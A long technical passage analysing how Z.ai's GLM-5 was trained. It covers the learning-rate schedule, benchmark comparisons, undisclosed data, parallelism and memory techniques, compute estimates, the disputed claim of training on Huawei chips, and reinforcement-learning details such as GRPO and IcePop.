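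GLM-4.5 had a higher peak learning rate than GLM-5, at 0.00025, and its rate followed a single cosine curve down to 0.000025 at the end of mid-training. Such a curve is nearly flat at the end, so most of GLM-4.5's mid-training probably took place close to that minimum. GLM-5 started mid-training at a higher rate than GLM-4.5 and finished at a lower one. The higher starting rate meant that the first repositories and agent runs could change the model more. Zeng and colleagues don't explain why the schedule changed.

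In early experiments for GLM-4.5, Z.ai also tried a schedule that holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. Models trained this way did worse on SimpleQA and MMLU, two tests of knowledge.

### Better at code, worse at mathematics

A base model's scores reflect what it learned from the training text more directly than the finished assistant's scores do. Zeng and colleagues compare GLM-5's base model with GLM-4.5's and two other Chinese base models on 14 tests.

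| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 26.6 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 82.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 87.2 | 87.8 | 86.1 | 88.3 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 88.4 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 88.9 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
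| PIQA | Everyday physical knowledge | 84.7 | – | 85.3 | 84.6 |
| EvalPlus | Short programs | 65.6 | 80.3 | 78.1 | 87.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems | 24.6 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 34.4 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 87.6 | 92.1 | 79.4 | 68.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 62.6 | 70.2 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| CLUEWSC | What Chinese pronouns refer to | 82.7 | – | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 90.1 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
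| C3 | Chinese reading comprehension | 78.6 | – | 83.1 | 80.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Factual questions in Chinese | 72.1 | 77.6 | 70.1 | 74.6 |

GLM-5 improves on GLM-4.5 on ten tests and has the highest score of the four models on both coding tests, probably in part because of the code collection. The world-knowledge classifier may explain the gains on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart, but a model with twice as many parameters can also store more facts.

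GLM-5 has the lowest mathematics scores of the four models. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, it got about 140 more wrong than GLM-4.5, a drop too large to be chance. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the drop, but several explanations are consistent with their description of the training data.

The rule against synthetic and template-based text may be the most likely cause. *GLM-4.5* mentions no such rule for its mathematics text. School word problems are easy to produce from templates, and websites publish large numbers of them with worked solutions. Filtering out these pages would remove the text most similar to GSM8K and have less effect on MATH, which matches the pattern in the scores. The filter may also have removed reworded copies of the test questions. In that case, some of GLM-4.5's lead would come from training on the answers.

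Two other changes could have reduced the number of exercises GLM-5 was trained on. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai repeated the most educational documents more often, while for GLM-5 it kept only those documents. If the scorer rated explanations more highly, this filter might have removed plain lists of problems and answers. More code in the training text could also have left less room for mathematics, but nobody outside Z.ai can check this without knowing the share of each type of text.

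The synthetic reasoning text in GLM-4.5's mid-training can't explain that model's lead, because Z.ai measured its scores at the end of pre-training, before the model had seen this text. The new attention design is also an unlikely cause, since Z.ai's smaller experiments gave almost equal GSM8K scores for the old design and the one it chose.

Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. All 14 of GLM-4.5's scores are identical to those in its own report, so Z.ai probably reused them instead of rerunning the tests. GSM8K results can depend on the examples in the prompt and on how the grading software finds the final number in an answer. A new test set-up could therefore have lowered GLM-5's score without any loss of ability.

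The weakness isn't visible in the finished model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*, lists scores of 92.7 for GLM-5 and 92.9 for GLM-4.7 on AIME 2026 I, a much harder mathematics competition.

### What Z.ai has not disclosed

Z.ai has not published a list of GLM-5's training datasets or the date of the newest text in them. It names a few sources, such as Software Heritage, but not the books or papers it used. NVIDIA's model card for a compressed version, *GLM-5-NVFP4*, lists both the type of training data and how Z.ai collected it as "Undisclosed".

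The share of each language is unknown too. The model card lists only English and Chinese. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai also used text in other languages from its own web crawl and from FineWeb-2, a public multilingual collection.

Without a stated cut-off date, programmers can't look up which versions of a software library the training text should cover. They can estimate the date by asking the model about recent events, but the last months before a cut-off are hard to detect because little had been written about them when the developer collected the text.

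Z.ai also doesn't explain what rights it had to use the text. The MIT licence covers the model's weights but not the books, papers and code used to train them. Public repositories have many licences, and some require anyone who reuses the code to credit its authors.

The missing list also makes some coding scores harder to interpret. SWE-bench, a widely used test, consists of real GitHub issues with public fixes, the same kind of material as the 10 million pairs in mid-training. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they removed the test's issues from that data. But they also test GLM-5 on SWE-rebench, which continually collects new issues, so a model is less likely to have seen the fixes in training.

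## How the training was spread over machines, and which chips it ran on

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For each parameter, the chips typically hold a 16-bit working copy (2 bytes), a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes), the gradient (4 bytes) and the Muon optimizer's running average of earlier gradients (4 bytes). At 14 bytes each, the 754 billion parameters in GLM-5's files need about 10.6 terabytes. An Nvidia H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so this data alone would fill 132 of them. Z.ai hasn't published all the number formats it used, so the actual total may differ.

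### Dividing the model and the text

Z.ai combined expert parallelism with pipeline and data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into stages, which are groups of consecutive layers on different chips. Data parallelism runs several copies of this whole arrangement on different texts and combines their gradients so that the copies stay identical.

Suppose four chips form a pipeline and each holds about 20 layers. In practice, each position in the pipeline would be a group of chips that share the experts. Chip 1 runs a small batch of text through its layers, passes the resulting vectors to chip 2 and starts on the next batch. Once chip 4 has computed the loss, the gradients travel back through the pipeline to chip 1. At the start of a training step, the later chips wait for their first batch, and at the end the chips run out of work one after another.

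Z.ai used an interleaved pipeline, which reduces this idle time. Each chip holds several shorter stages, such as layers 1–10 and 41–50, so the first batch reaches the last chip sooner. In the ideal case,

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)

where p is the number of chips in the pipeline, v the number of stages per chip and m the number of small batches in a training step. With 16 chips and 64 small batches, the idle time is 23% of the working time if each chip has one stage, and 6% if it has four.

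### Saving memory

The MTP layer makes it hard to give every chip an equal share of the model. It needs the embedding matrix, a full transformer layer with 256 experts, and the output matrix. In the technical report *GLM-5*, Zeng and colleagues describe putting the output part on the last stage, where it shares one matrix with the main model, and the rest on the stage before. Sharing the matrix avoids a second copy of its 0.95 billion parameters, which would take about 13 GB at 14 bytes each. The split also keeps the large transformer layer off the last stage.

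Interleaving creates a problem with gradients. A chip adds up the gradients from all the small batches in a training step, and in a simple set-up it needs a full-size buffer for each of its stages. Z.ai divided the finished gradients among the d data-parallel copies, so that each chip permanently stores only 1/d of them. It kept full-size buffers for just two stages at a time. While a chip adds up gradients for one stage in the first buffer, it combines the other buffer's contents with those of the other copies, and then the buffers swap roles. If G is the size of one full buffer, the memory falls from

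v × G to v × G / d + 2G

With six stages per chip, 10 GB per buffer and 16 copies, the method cuts buffer memory from 60 GB to about 24 GB. With only two stages per chip, it would save nothing. The copies probably have to exchange gradients several times per step instead of once, but Zeng and colleagues found no extra delay in practice, since the exchange happens during other work.

The Muon optimizer orthogonalizes whole matrices, so a chip can't update its share of a matrix without seeing the rest, as it can with the many optimizers that treat each weight separately. A simple implementation therefore gathers all the parameters on every data-parallel chip, which briefly uses a lot of memory and sends the same data many times. Z.ai made each chip gather only what it needs to update the parameters assigned to it. With 96 matrices and 16 chips, for example, each chip would gather six matrices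 instead of 96. The chips also compute some updates while data for others is still arriving.

Activations, the intermediate results of the layers, also take up memory because a chip needs them again when the gradients come back, and by then the first chip in the pipeline has started several more batches. For a single sequence of 202,752 tokens, the inputs to GLM-5's 78 layers take up about 194 GB at 16 bits, not counting results inside the layers. Z.ai moved some activations to host memory, the server's ordinary memory, and fetched them back one layer at a time. It discarded others and recomputed them when needed. Zeng and colleagues report "near-zero overhead" for the transfers, which they scheduled to avoid competing with traffic between pipeline stages and between experts.

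The last step of the model also produces a large amount of temporary data, because it scores each of the 154,880 tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the text. For 202,752 positions, that is 31 billion scores, or about 126 GB at 32 bits each. Z.ai divided the sequence into chunks and computed the scores, loss and gradients for one chunk before starting the next. With 50 chunks, the peak memory for the scores would fall to about 2.5 GB. Very small chunks would use the chips poorly, which limits how many chunks are practical.

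### Keeping the chips busy

During the backward pass through the pipeline, each layer requires two calculations. One finds the gradient for the layer's input, which the previous stage needs to continue. The other finds the gradient for the layer's weights, which isn't needed until the end of the training step. Z.ai postponed some of the weight calculations to fill idle time, but limited how many because their inputs had to be stored for longer.

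Long texts make the workload uneven between chips even when every chip receives the same number of tokens. Z.ai still used dense attention at this stage, so one document of 200,000 tokens would take roughly six times as much work as fifty documents of 4,000 tokens. The chips with the short documents would then be idle most of the time.

To reduce the waiting, Z.ai reordered sequences by the work they required and moved some of the attention calculation to less busy chips. It also let several chips share one long sequence (context parallelism) and varied the number of chips in each group, so a very long document might get 16 chips and a shorter one two. The chips in a group have to exchange queries, keys and values, and Z.ai overlapped the transfers inside each server with the slower ones between servers.

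All of this is sound engineering, and much of it builds on published methods. Zeng and colleagues describe the savings without giving figures, so how much Z.ai gained is unknown. They also leave out the cluster's size, the length of the run, and the utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work.

### How much computation the training took

The amount of arithmetic can be estimated without knowing the hardware. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. The return trip takes about twice as many operations, since it has to find gradients for both the inputs and the weights. This gives six operations per parameter and token:

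6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴

The next step is to divide by the speed of a cluster. The table compares three cases.

| Chips | Useful operations per second, per chip | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 343 trillion | 113 days |
| 10,000 | 100 trillion | 79 days |
| 100,000 | 100 trillion | 8 days |

The first row uses the number of H800s that DeepSeek reported for DeepSeek-V3, and the speed calculated from DeepSeek-V3's chip hours and token count. The speed in the other rows is about a quarter to a third of the peak usually given for a Huawei Ascend 910B. That is a reasonable assumption because in 2025 Huawei reported 30% utilization for Pangu Ultra MoE, a model of nearly GLM-5's size that it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

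The estimate of 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations is somewhat low because it omits the comparison of token pairs in attention, which adds 1.7 × 10²⁴, mostly in pre-training and the 128K stage. It also omits three runs of the MTP layer, which add about 0.8 × 10²⁴. Including both raises the estimated time from 79 days to about 107, not counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Even so, either Nvidia or Huawei chips could have completed the run in the six and a half months between the releases of GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, so the arithmetic doesn't show which ones Z.ai used.

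Reliability is a bigger obstacle than raw speed. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, because of unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running the finished model). The same article reports that a Huawei-led team says it post-trained DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion parameters on the newer Ascend 910C, but notes that pre-training from scratch is more demanding and expensive. Pangu Ultra MoE suggests that a large pre-training run on Ascend is possible, at least for Huawei's own engineers.

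### How the Huawei training claim spread

Several articles state that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips with MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for neural networks. The claim traces to an ambiguous sentence in a Reuters report of 11 February 2026, which said, citing a company statement, that the model was "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The report named Ascend and products from Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin.

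The more natural reading of the Reuters sentence is that Z.ai prepared the model to run on each of the four companies' chips. Because "developed" suggests training and "for inference" suggests serving, the sentence could just about mean that Z.ai trained the model on chips originally designed for inference. But the four companies make different chips with different software, and a single training run across all of them would have been newsworthy in itself. The next paragraph of the story says Beijing is encouraging companies to use Chinese chips for both training and inference, which may have added to the confusion. The story doesn't mention MindSpore.

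The claim about training was circulating by 16 February. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that lists the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 in the article's byline, repeated it and credited the websites WinBuzzer and DigitalApplied. It added that the claim still needed independent confirmation. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* credits Reuters, but the Reuters story on the release does not contain the claim. AI-Radar presented it as a rumour.

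AI Productivity's *China's GLM-5 Matches Frontier Models on Key Benchmarks Using Zero Nvidia Chips* presents the rumour as fact and gives a figure of 100,000 Ascend 910B processors. A cluster of that size is possible, but it is about ten times what the job required. With Z.ai's batch size of 64 million tokens, each chip would have had only 640 tokens to process per training step, and the chips would have spent much of their time exchanging data. The figure would be easier to believe as a count of all the chips available to the company, but the article explicitly gives it as the number used to train GLM-5.

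### GLM-Image and Z.ai's own statements

Z.ai did train one model, the image generator GLM-Image, on Huawei hardware. It released the model, which has about 16 billion parameters, in January 2026 and announced that it had trained it entirely on Ascend chips with MindSpore. This is probably where the MindSpore detail comes from. Before GLM-5 was released, Rui Dai's developer guide *GLM-5* cited GLM-Image's training on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and suggested that GLM-5 might not need Nvidia chips either. Readers who expected this could easily have taken the Reuters sentence as confirmation.

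For GLM-5, by contrast, Z.ai's release announcement covers deploying the model on chips from companies other than Nvidia. In the technical report, Zeng and colleagues call GLM-5 "full-stack adapted to Chinese GPU ecosystems" and say this work extends from low-level chip code to "upper-level inference frameworks". Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) likewise describes the work with Huawei, Moore Threads and Cambricon as "deep inference adaptation", but that phrase comes from an AI-generated summary attached to the article, so it deserves less weight than Z.ai's own words.

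Z.ai's silence about the training hardware suggests that GLM-5 was not pre-trained on Ascend. Pre-training a 744-billion-parameter model on those chips would have been a much greater achievement than training GLM-Image, whose hardware Z.ai had publicised only a month earlier. It is hard to see why the company would advertise only the smaller success. It might have wanted to avoid drawing attention to its suppliers, but it would have had the same reason to keep quiet about GLM-Image.

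### Clues in the technical report

The best technical evidence about which chips Z.ai used comes from reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues tried several programs for picking the indexer's top tokens and found that versions written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, made training deteriorate after only a few steps. They must therefore have run CUDA code, which Ascend chips don't run directly, so Z.ai probably used some Nvidia hardware to develop GLM-5. But some other Chinese chipmakers offer software that translates CUDA programs, and an experiment during reinforcement learning doesn't show which chips Z.ai used for pre-training.

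For the actual training, Z.ai chose torch.topk, a PyTorch function. This is evidence against the use of MindSpore, at least for this stage. It is hardly evidence against the use of Huawei's Ascend chips, because an extension lets PyTorch run on them. SGLang, which generated the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, also supports both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

Z.ai generated those attempts in FP8. Nvidia's H800 can calculate in FP8 directly, while Huawei's Ascend 910B has no hardware for it. FP8 therefore fits Nvidia better, but it doesn't rule out the Ascend, because software can store weights in FP8 and convert them to 16 bits for the calculation, which still saves memory traffic. Other details fit either company's chips. One set-up uses 64-way parallelism over eight servers, which suggests eight chips per server, and both Nvidia and Huawei sell servers with eight. The GLM-5 paper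 often uses the word "GPU", but it also uses it for Chinese chips, including Huawei's.

Zeng and colleagues justified the reduced number of attention heads by citing hardware other than the H800, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. However, their argument concerns decoding, which matters for serving, and the change left the amount of training computation about the same. The other hardware could even be from Nvidia. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, can do only about 37 operations for each byte it reads from memory, compared with about 300 for the H800, so having fewer heads would help a lot on the H20.

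Together, these clues make it unlikely that Z.ai trained GLM-5 using only Huawei's Ascend chips and only MindSpore. Z.ai may still have done some or even most of the pre-training on Huawei chips.

### What the Entity List prevents

The Federal Register notice (2025) of US sanctions on the Zhipu group doesn't support the Huawei claim, though some articles treat the sanctions as evidence for it, reasoning that Z.ai couldn't buy Nvidia chips and so must have used Chinese ones. On 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, added ten companies of the group to the Entity List. One of them is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, listed with the alias "Zhipu AI". According to BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the ten companies were added because they advance China's military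 modernisation through AI research.

Since then, supplying these companies with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules has required a licence. The notice sets a "presumption of denial", so BIS will normally refuse applications. The requirement covers exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China. The US government had already restricted sales of Nvidia's fastest chips to all Chinese buyers. The listing extended the restriction on Zhipu to weaker chips that other Chinese companies could still buy.

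The notice doesn't require Zhipu to give up or stop using chips it already had. Nvidia legally sold the H800 in China until late 2023, so Zhipu or its data-centre partners could have built up a stock. Goods already on their way on 16 January could also still arrive under the old rules if they were exported before 18 February. The notice doesn't mention renting computing time from a company that isn't on the list, although other rules may apply to that.

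In a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, Zhipu said that the decision had no factual basis, that the company had all the core technology it needed, and that it expected no significant effect on its business. Its later releases suggest that it kept access to a lot of computing power. GLM-4.5 came out six months after the listing, and its training took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. GLM-5 took about 1.5 times as many. The cluster that trained GLM-4.5, whatever chips it used, could have trained GLM-5 in a somewhat longer run.

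Even a cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips may contain parts from outside mainland China. AI Productivity describes GLM-5's hardware as entirely Chinese, with chips made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. But Malay Mail (2025) reported that when Washington blacklisted Zhipu, it also blacklisted another company, Sophgo, because a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo in Taiwan had illegally ended up in a Huawei AI processor.

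### Later reports and the missing record

By summer 2026, similar claims had appeared about GLM-5.2. The headline of *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes that model as "powered by Huawei silicon", which could refer to training or serving. A week later, *Z.ai desafía a OpenAI y Anthropic* (MADBOXPC, 2026) stated that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips instead of Nvidia hardware. Neither article is good evidence about GLM-5, which came out four months before GLM-5.2.

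Better evidence of a move to Chinese chips appeared in July. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) reports that part of the new data center is already running and that Z.ai intends to train its leading models there. The company also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. TechNode presents this as fact, but 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), which retells the same Bloomberg story in more detail, attributes it to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

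Any one of those clusters could have trained GLM-5 in about three months at the speed assumed above. But neither article gives a start date for the clusters, and the data centre opened five months after GLM-5's release. 凤凰网科技 describes the data centre as an important step towards replacing restricted Nvidia chips, which suggests the replacement was still under way in July.

In August, Z.ai called the test of GLM-5.3-Flash its first attempt to use a cluster of Chinese chips under large-scale traffic, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The statement concerns serving, so it doesn't contradict earlier training on such chips, but it does suggest that Z.ai still had limited experience with large clusters of Chinese chips half a year after GLM-5.

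Financial data has not yet helped identify the hardware used to train GLM-5. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses Z.ai's reported computing costs, but it covers spending from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and models released up to the third quarter of 2025, so it leaves out GLM-5. Its main finding is that most research computing goes into experiments and other work besides the final training run. Even in later accounts, then, a company's total spending or chip count would be weak evidence of the hardware used for a particular model.

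Z.ai could settle the question most simply by clearly stating which chips it used. DeepSeek named the type and number of chips for DeepSeek-V3, and Z.ai named the servers for GLM-Image. A statement on GLM-5 would have to cover each training stage separately, because a company can pre-train a model on one make of chip and do the reinforcement learning on another. Job records from the cluster would be stronger evidence if they showed the chip type, the dates and the number of tokens processed. Purchase or rental contracts would show only which chips Z.ai had available.

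## Fine-tuning, reasoning training and distillation

Zeng and colleagues' technical report *GLM-5* describes how fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation turned the base model into an assistant, but gives no ablation results for these stages. Without ablations, which change one training step and measure the effect on test scores, it is hard to tell which steps mattered.

### Fine-tuning on examples

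The examples for supervised fine-tuning fall into three groups. General chat covers questions, writing, translation, role-play and long conversations. Reasoning covers mathematics, science and programming problems. Coding and agent data covers website and server code, tool calls, and complete runs by coding and search agents. Z.ai used far more coding and agent data than it did for GLM-4.5. Examples could be up to 202,752 tokens long, which is the full context window.

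Z.ai chose the examples differently in each group. For chat, it aimed for more concise and logical answers than GLM-4.5's. For mathematics and science, it kept only problems that were hard for GLM-4.7. For logic puzzles with checkable solutions, it generated many answers and kept the correct ones, a method called rejection sampling. For agent tasks, it built environments in which an agent could run real commands, and collected the good runs.

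Even a successful agent run often contains mistakes. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in how a program prints dates. It edits the wrong file, runs the tests, reads the error message and then edits the right file. Training on the whole run would teach the model to make the first edit as well as the second. Deleting the first edit would remove the practice in recovering from a mistake. Z.ai instead kept the wrong steps in the text and masked them in the loss:

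loss = −Σₜ mₜ log p(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in a wrong step and 1 for tokens the model should learn to write. The wrong step stays in the context when the model predicts later tokens, so the model learns what to do after such a step without learning to produce it.

The method depends on identifying the wrong steps, because the model learns to imitate any that aren't masked. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they identified them. A failed test run, for example, may be a mistake or a sensible way to gather information.

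### Three thinking modes

Like most recent models, GLM-5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, which Z.ai calls thinking. Z.ai fine-tuned the model to use this reasoning in three ways, which the company's documentation page *thinking mode* explains.

With **interleaved thinking**, the model reasons before every tool call and every reply. If a user asks for the cheapest train to Vienna that arrives before 6 pm, the model might search for fares, find that the cheapest train arrives at 7 pm, and search again for earlier ones. A model that reasoned only once, at the start, would have to plan the second search before reading the results of the first.

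**Preserved thinking** keeps the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation in the context, so the model doesn't have to repeat it. For example, if the model works out during a coding session that two parts of a program must not write to a shared file at the same time, it can use that reasoning when the user later asks for another change. The developer's software has to send the old reasoning back unchanged. The server can reuse its KV cache only up to the first difference, so after an edit it must reprocess everything from that point on. Keeping old reasoning also leaves less room in the context window for other text.

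**Turn-level thinking** lets the user switch reasoning on or off for each request. For example, someone might turn it off to reword an error message and on again to find the bug that caused it. Z.ai introduced this switch with GLM-4.7, but users can't turn thinking off in GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.4.

GLM-5's preserved thinking is on by default for subscribers to Z.ai's coding service but off by default in the standard API. A developer who tests the model as a coding agent through the standard API may therefore get worse results than a subscriber would.

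### Turning rewards into updates

The first round of reinforcement learning trained GLM-5 on reasoning problems. A judge model or checking program gave each answer a reward R of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If π(y) is the model's probability of writing answer y, its average reward is

J = Σ π(y)R(y)

Training needs to know how J changes with the parameters. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so

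∇J = average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over the model's own answers

The software can generate some answers and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. A well-chosen number makes the estimate of that average much less noisy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method Z.ai built on, uses the average reward of several answers to the same problem. It then divides by the standard deviation to get each answer's **advantage**:

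Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Z.ai generated 32 answers per problem. If eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +5.57 and the others get −0.18, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not that token helped.

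The full objective, which training tries to increase, averages this expression over all tokens in each answer and then over all answers:

pop(ρ) × min(rÂ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28) × Â)

The ratio r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the answer. It matters when the software updates the model several times on the same answers, because the model could otherwise change too much based on outdated data. The clip function limits r to the range 0.8 to 1.28. The objective therefore stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it has become 28% more likely, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it has become 20% less likely.

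The wider upper limit lets the probability of an unlikely token rise further, for example from 1% to 1.28% instead of 1.2%. A token that starts above about 78% can't reach the limit, since no probability exceeds 100%. The change may help the model keep trying different approaches, but Zeng and colleagues don't explain why they chose the wider limit.

The limits may have had no effect. Zeng and colleagues describe this training as "entirely on-policy", which means the current model generates the answers it learns from. Clipping would then apply only if Z.ai split a batch of answers into several updates, because with one update per batch, r would always be exactly 1.

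### Filtering out mismatched tokens

The factor pop(ρ) deals with a mismatch between the program that generates the answers (the inference engine) and the one that computes the updates (the training engine). Both load the same weights but can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they round numbers differently and add them in different orders. Z.ai generated GLM-5's answers with 8-bit numbers. *GLM-5.2 744B-A40B with 256xH100*, a public recipe for the successor model in slime, Z.ai's reinforcement learning software, combines 8-bit generation with 16-bit training.

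A mixture of experts makes the mismatch worse. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and that changes the input to every later layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement between the training and inference engines and found that different expert choices greatly increased the number of extreme disagreements.

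The ratio ρ measures the mismatch for each token:

ρ = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

Both probabilities use the weights that generated the answer. Multiplying by ρ corrects for the mismatch on average. If a token appears in the generated answers twice as often as the training engine would expect, ρ is 0.5 and the token counts half as much. But a few very large ratios can dominate an update, so Z.ai adopted a filter called **IcePop**:

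pop(ρ) = ρ if ½ ≤ ρ ≤ 2, and 0 otherwise

The table shows three tokens from correct answers with an advantage of 1.73. It assumes the software has already made one update on this batch, so r can differ from 1.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the inference engine | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability in the training engine | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ρ | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
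| Probability after the first update | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| r | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Contribution to the objective | 0.90 × 1.10 × 1.73 = 1.71 | 0 | 0.75 × 1.28 × 1.73 = 1.66 |
| Effect of the next update | Raises the probability | None, because of IcePop | None, because of clipping |

Token B may have been a good choice, but the two engines assign it probabilities that differ too much for its update to be reliable. The other tokens in the answer are still used for training.

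### How well IcePop works

IcePop comes from *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the technical report on the trillion-parameter reasoning model Ring-1T. Training that model with ordinary GRPO became unstable as the gradients and the gap between the engines grew quickly, which IcePop largely prevented. In a separate test, a 16.8-billion-parameter model also scored higher on a mathematics competition when trained with IcePop than with a method that only caps large ratios.

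Z.ai trained GLM-5 only on tokens with ratios from 0.5 to 2, whereas the original range, used for Ring-1T, was 0.5 to 5. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the stricter upper limit. Without an ablation, it is impossible to say whether 2 was a better limit than 5 for GLM-5 or merely good enough.

Zeng and colleagues say they also removed a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, to speed up learning. Ring-1T had effectively done the same, since its published formula includes the penalty but its training settings give it a weight of zero.

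Other groups have found such filters useful. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on another model, calls filtering on both sides "critical" because the mismatch could otherwise cause a crash several days into a run. Its filter used a range of 0.5 to 5. Yu and colleagues compared several corrections on three smaller mixture-of-experts models, training each on school word problems. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests. CIS, their own method, caps the ratio more tightly for tokens the model is confident about.

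| Model | No correction | IcePop | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0 | 34.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

Training with IcePop beats training without correction on all three models, but only the first model's gain clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs. These runs were also far shorter than a flagship model's training, where the main benefit may be avoiding a collapse rather than gaining a point or two.

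Yu and colleagues also point to a weakness of fixed limits. The same disagreement between the engines changes the ratio much more for an unlikely token than for a likely one. If the inference engine gives a token a probability above 50%, the token's ratio can't exceed 2. IcePop therefore mostly removes unlikely tokens, some of which may be unusual steps that lead to a right answer.

### Problems of the right difficulty

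Z.ai mixed four kinds of problems in the reasoning round, in roughly equal shares:

- **Mathematics and science** problems came from public datasets and from collections that Z.ai developed with annotation companies.
- **Code** included contest problems, mainly from the website Codeforces and datasets such as TACO, and scientific programming tasks that Z.ai reduced to the smallest piece of code needed for a right answer.
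- **Tool-integrated reasoning** used the harder mathematics and science problems again, along with new questions designed to require external tools.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all 32 answers are right or all are wrong, because every advantage is then zero. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p³² − (1 − p)³²

This is nearly 100% for p = 0.5, but only 28% for p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, and 3% for p = 0.001. Problems that are far too easy or far too hard waste most of the computation used on them.

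For mathematics and science, Z.ai therefore focused on problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, could. Zeng and colleagues call these stronger models "teacher models", but the only role they describe for them is showing that a problem can be solved. This check is useful because a problem that no model can solve may have a wrong answer in the dataset, and training on it would then reward mistakes.

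Zeng and colleagues report steady and significant gains in all four areas but give no scores from before and after this round. They also don't compare the mixture with training on one area at a time, so it's unknown whether training on one area improved results in the others.

### Why the choice of 2,048 tokens had to be repeatable

Sparse attention created another source of mismatch. In each layer, a small program called an operator picks the 2,048 tokens that the indexer scored highest. Z.ai found that reinforcement learning was very sensitive to this operator. With fast but non-deterministic operators, which can give different results for the same input, performance fell sharply after a few steps.

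The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, also fell sharply. When entropy drops, the model writes nearly the same answer every time, so it stops finding better ones.

In *HyScale*, a paper on faster training with sparse attention, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain how such an operator can change the result. Many parts of the chip work at once and write down candidate tokens in whatever order they finish. If several tokens tie for the last place in the selection, this order decides which of them gets in. It also determines the order in which attention adds up the selected values, which can change the sum because of rounding. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, because each step rounds 100.4 back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

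A difference like this is harmless in a single layer, but GLM-5 makes a selection in each of its 78 layers, and a small change in one layer can alter which tokens and experts are chosen in the next. The two engines then assign different probabilities to many tokens.

Z.ai solved the problem with PyTorch's torch.topk function, which is slightly slower than the specialised operators but always makes the same selection from the same scores. Z.ai also froze the indexer during reinforcement learning, which sped up training and avoided unstable learning in the indexer. The indexer's choices could still change, because its input vectors came from layers that were still being trained.

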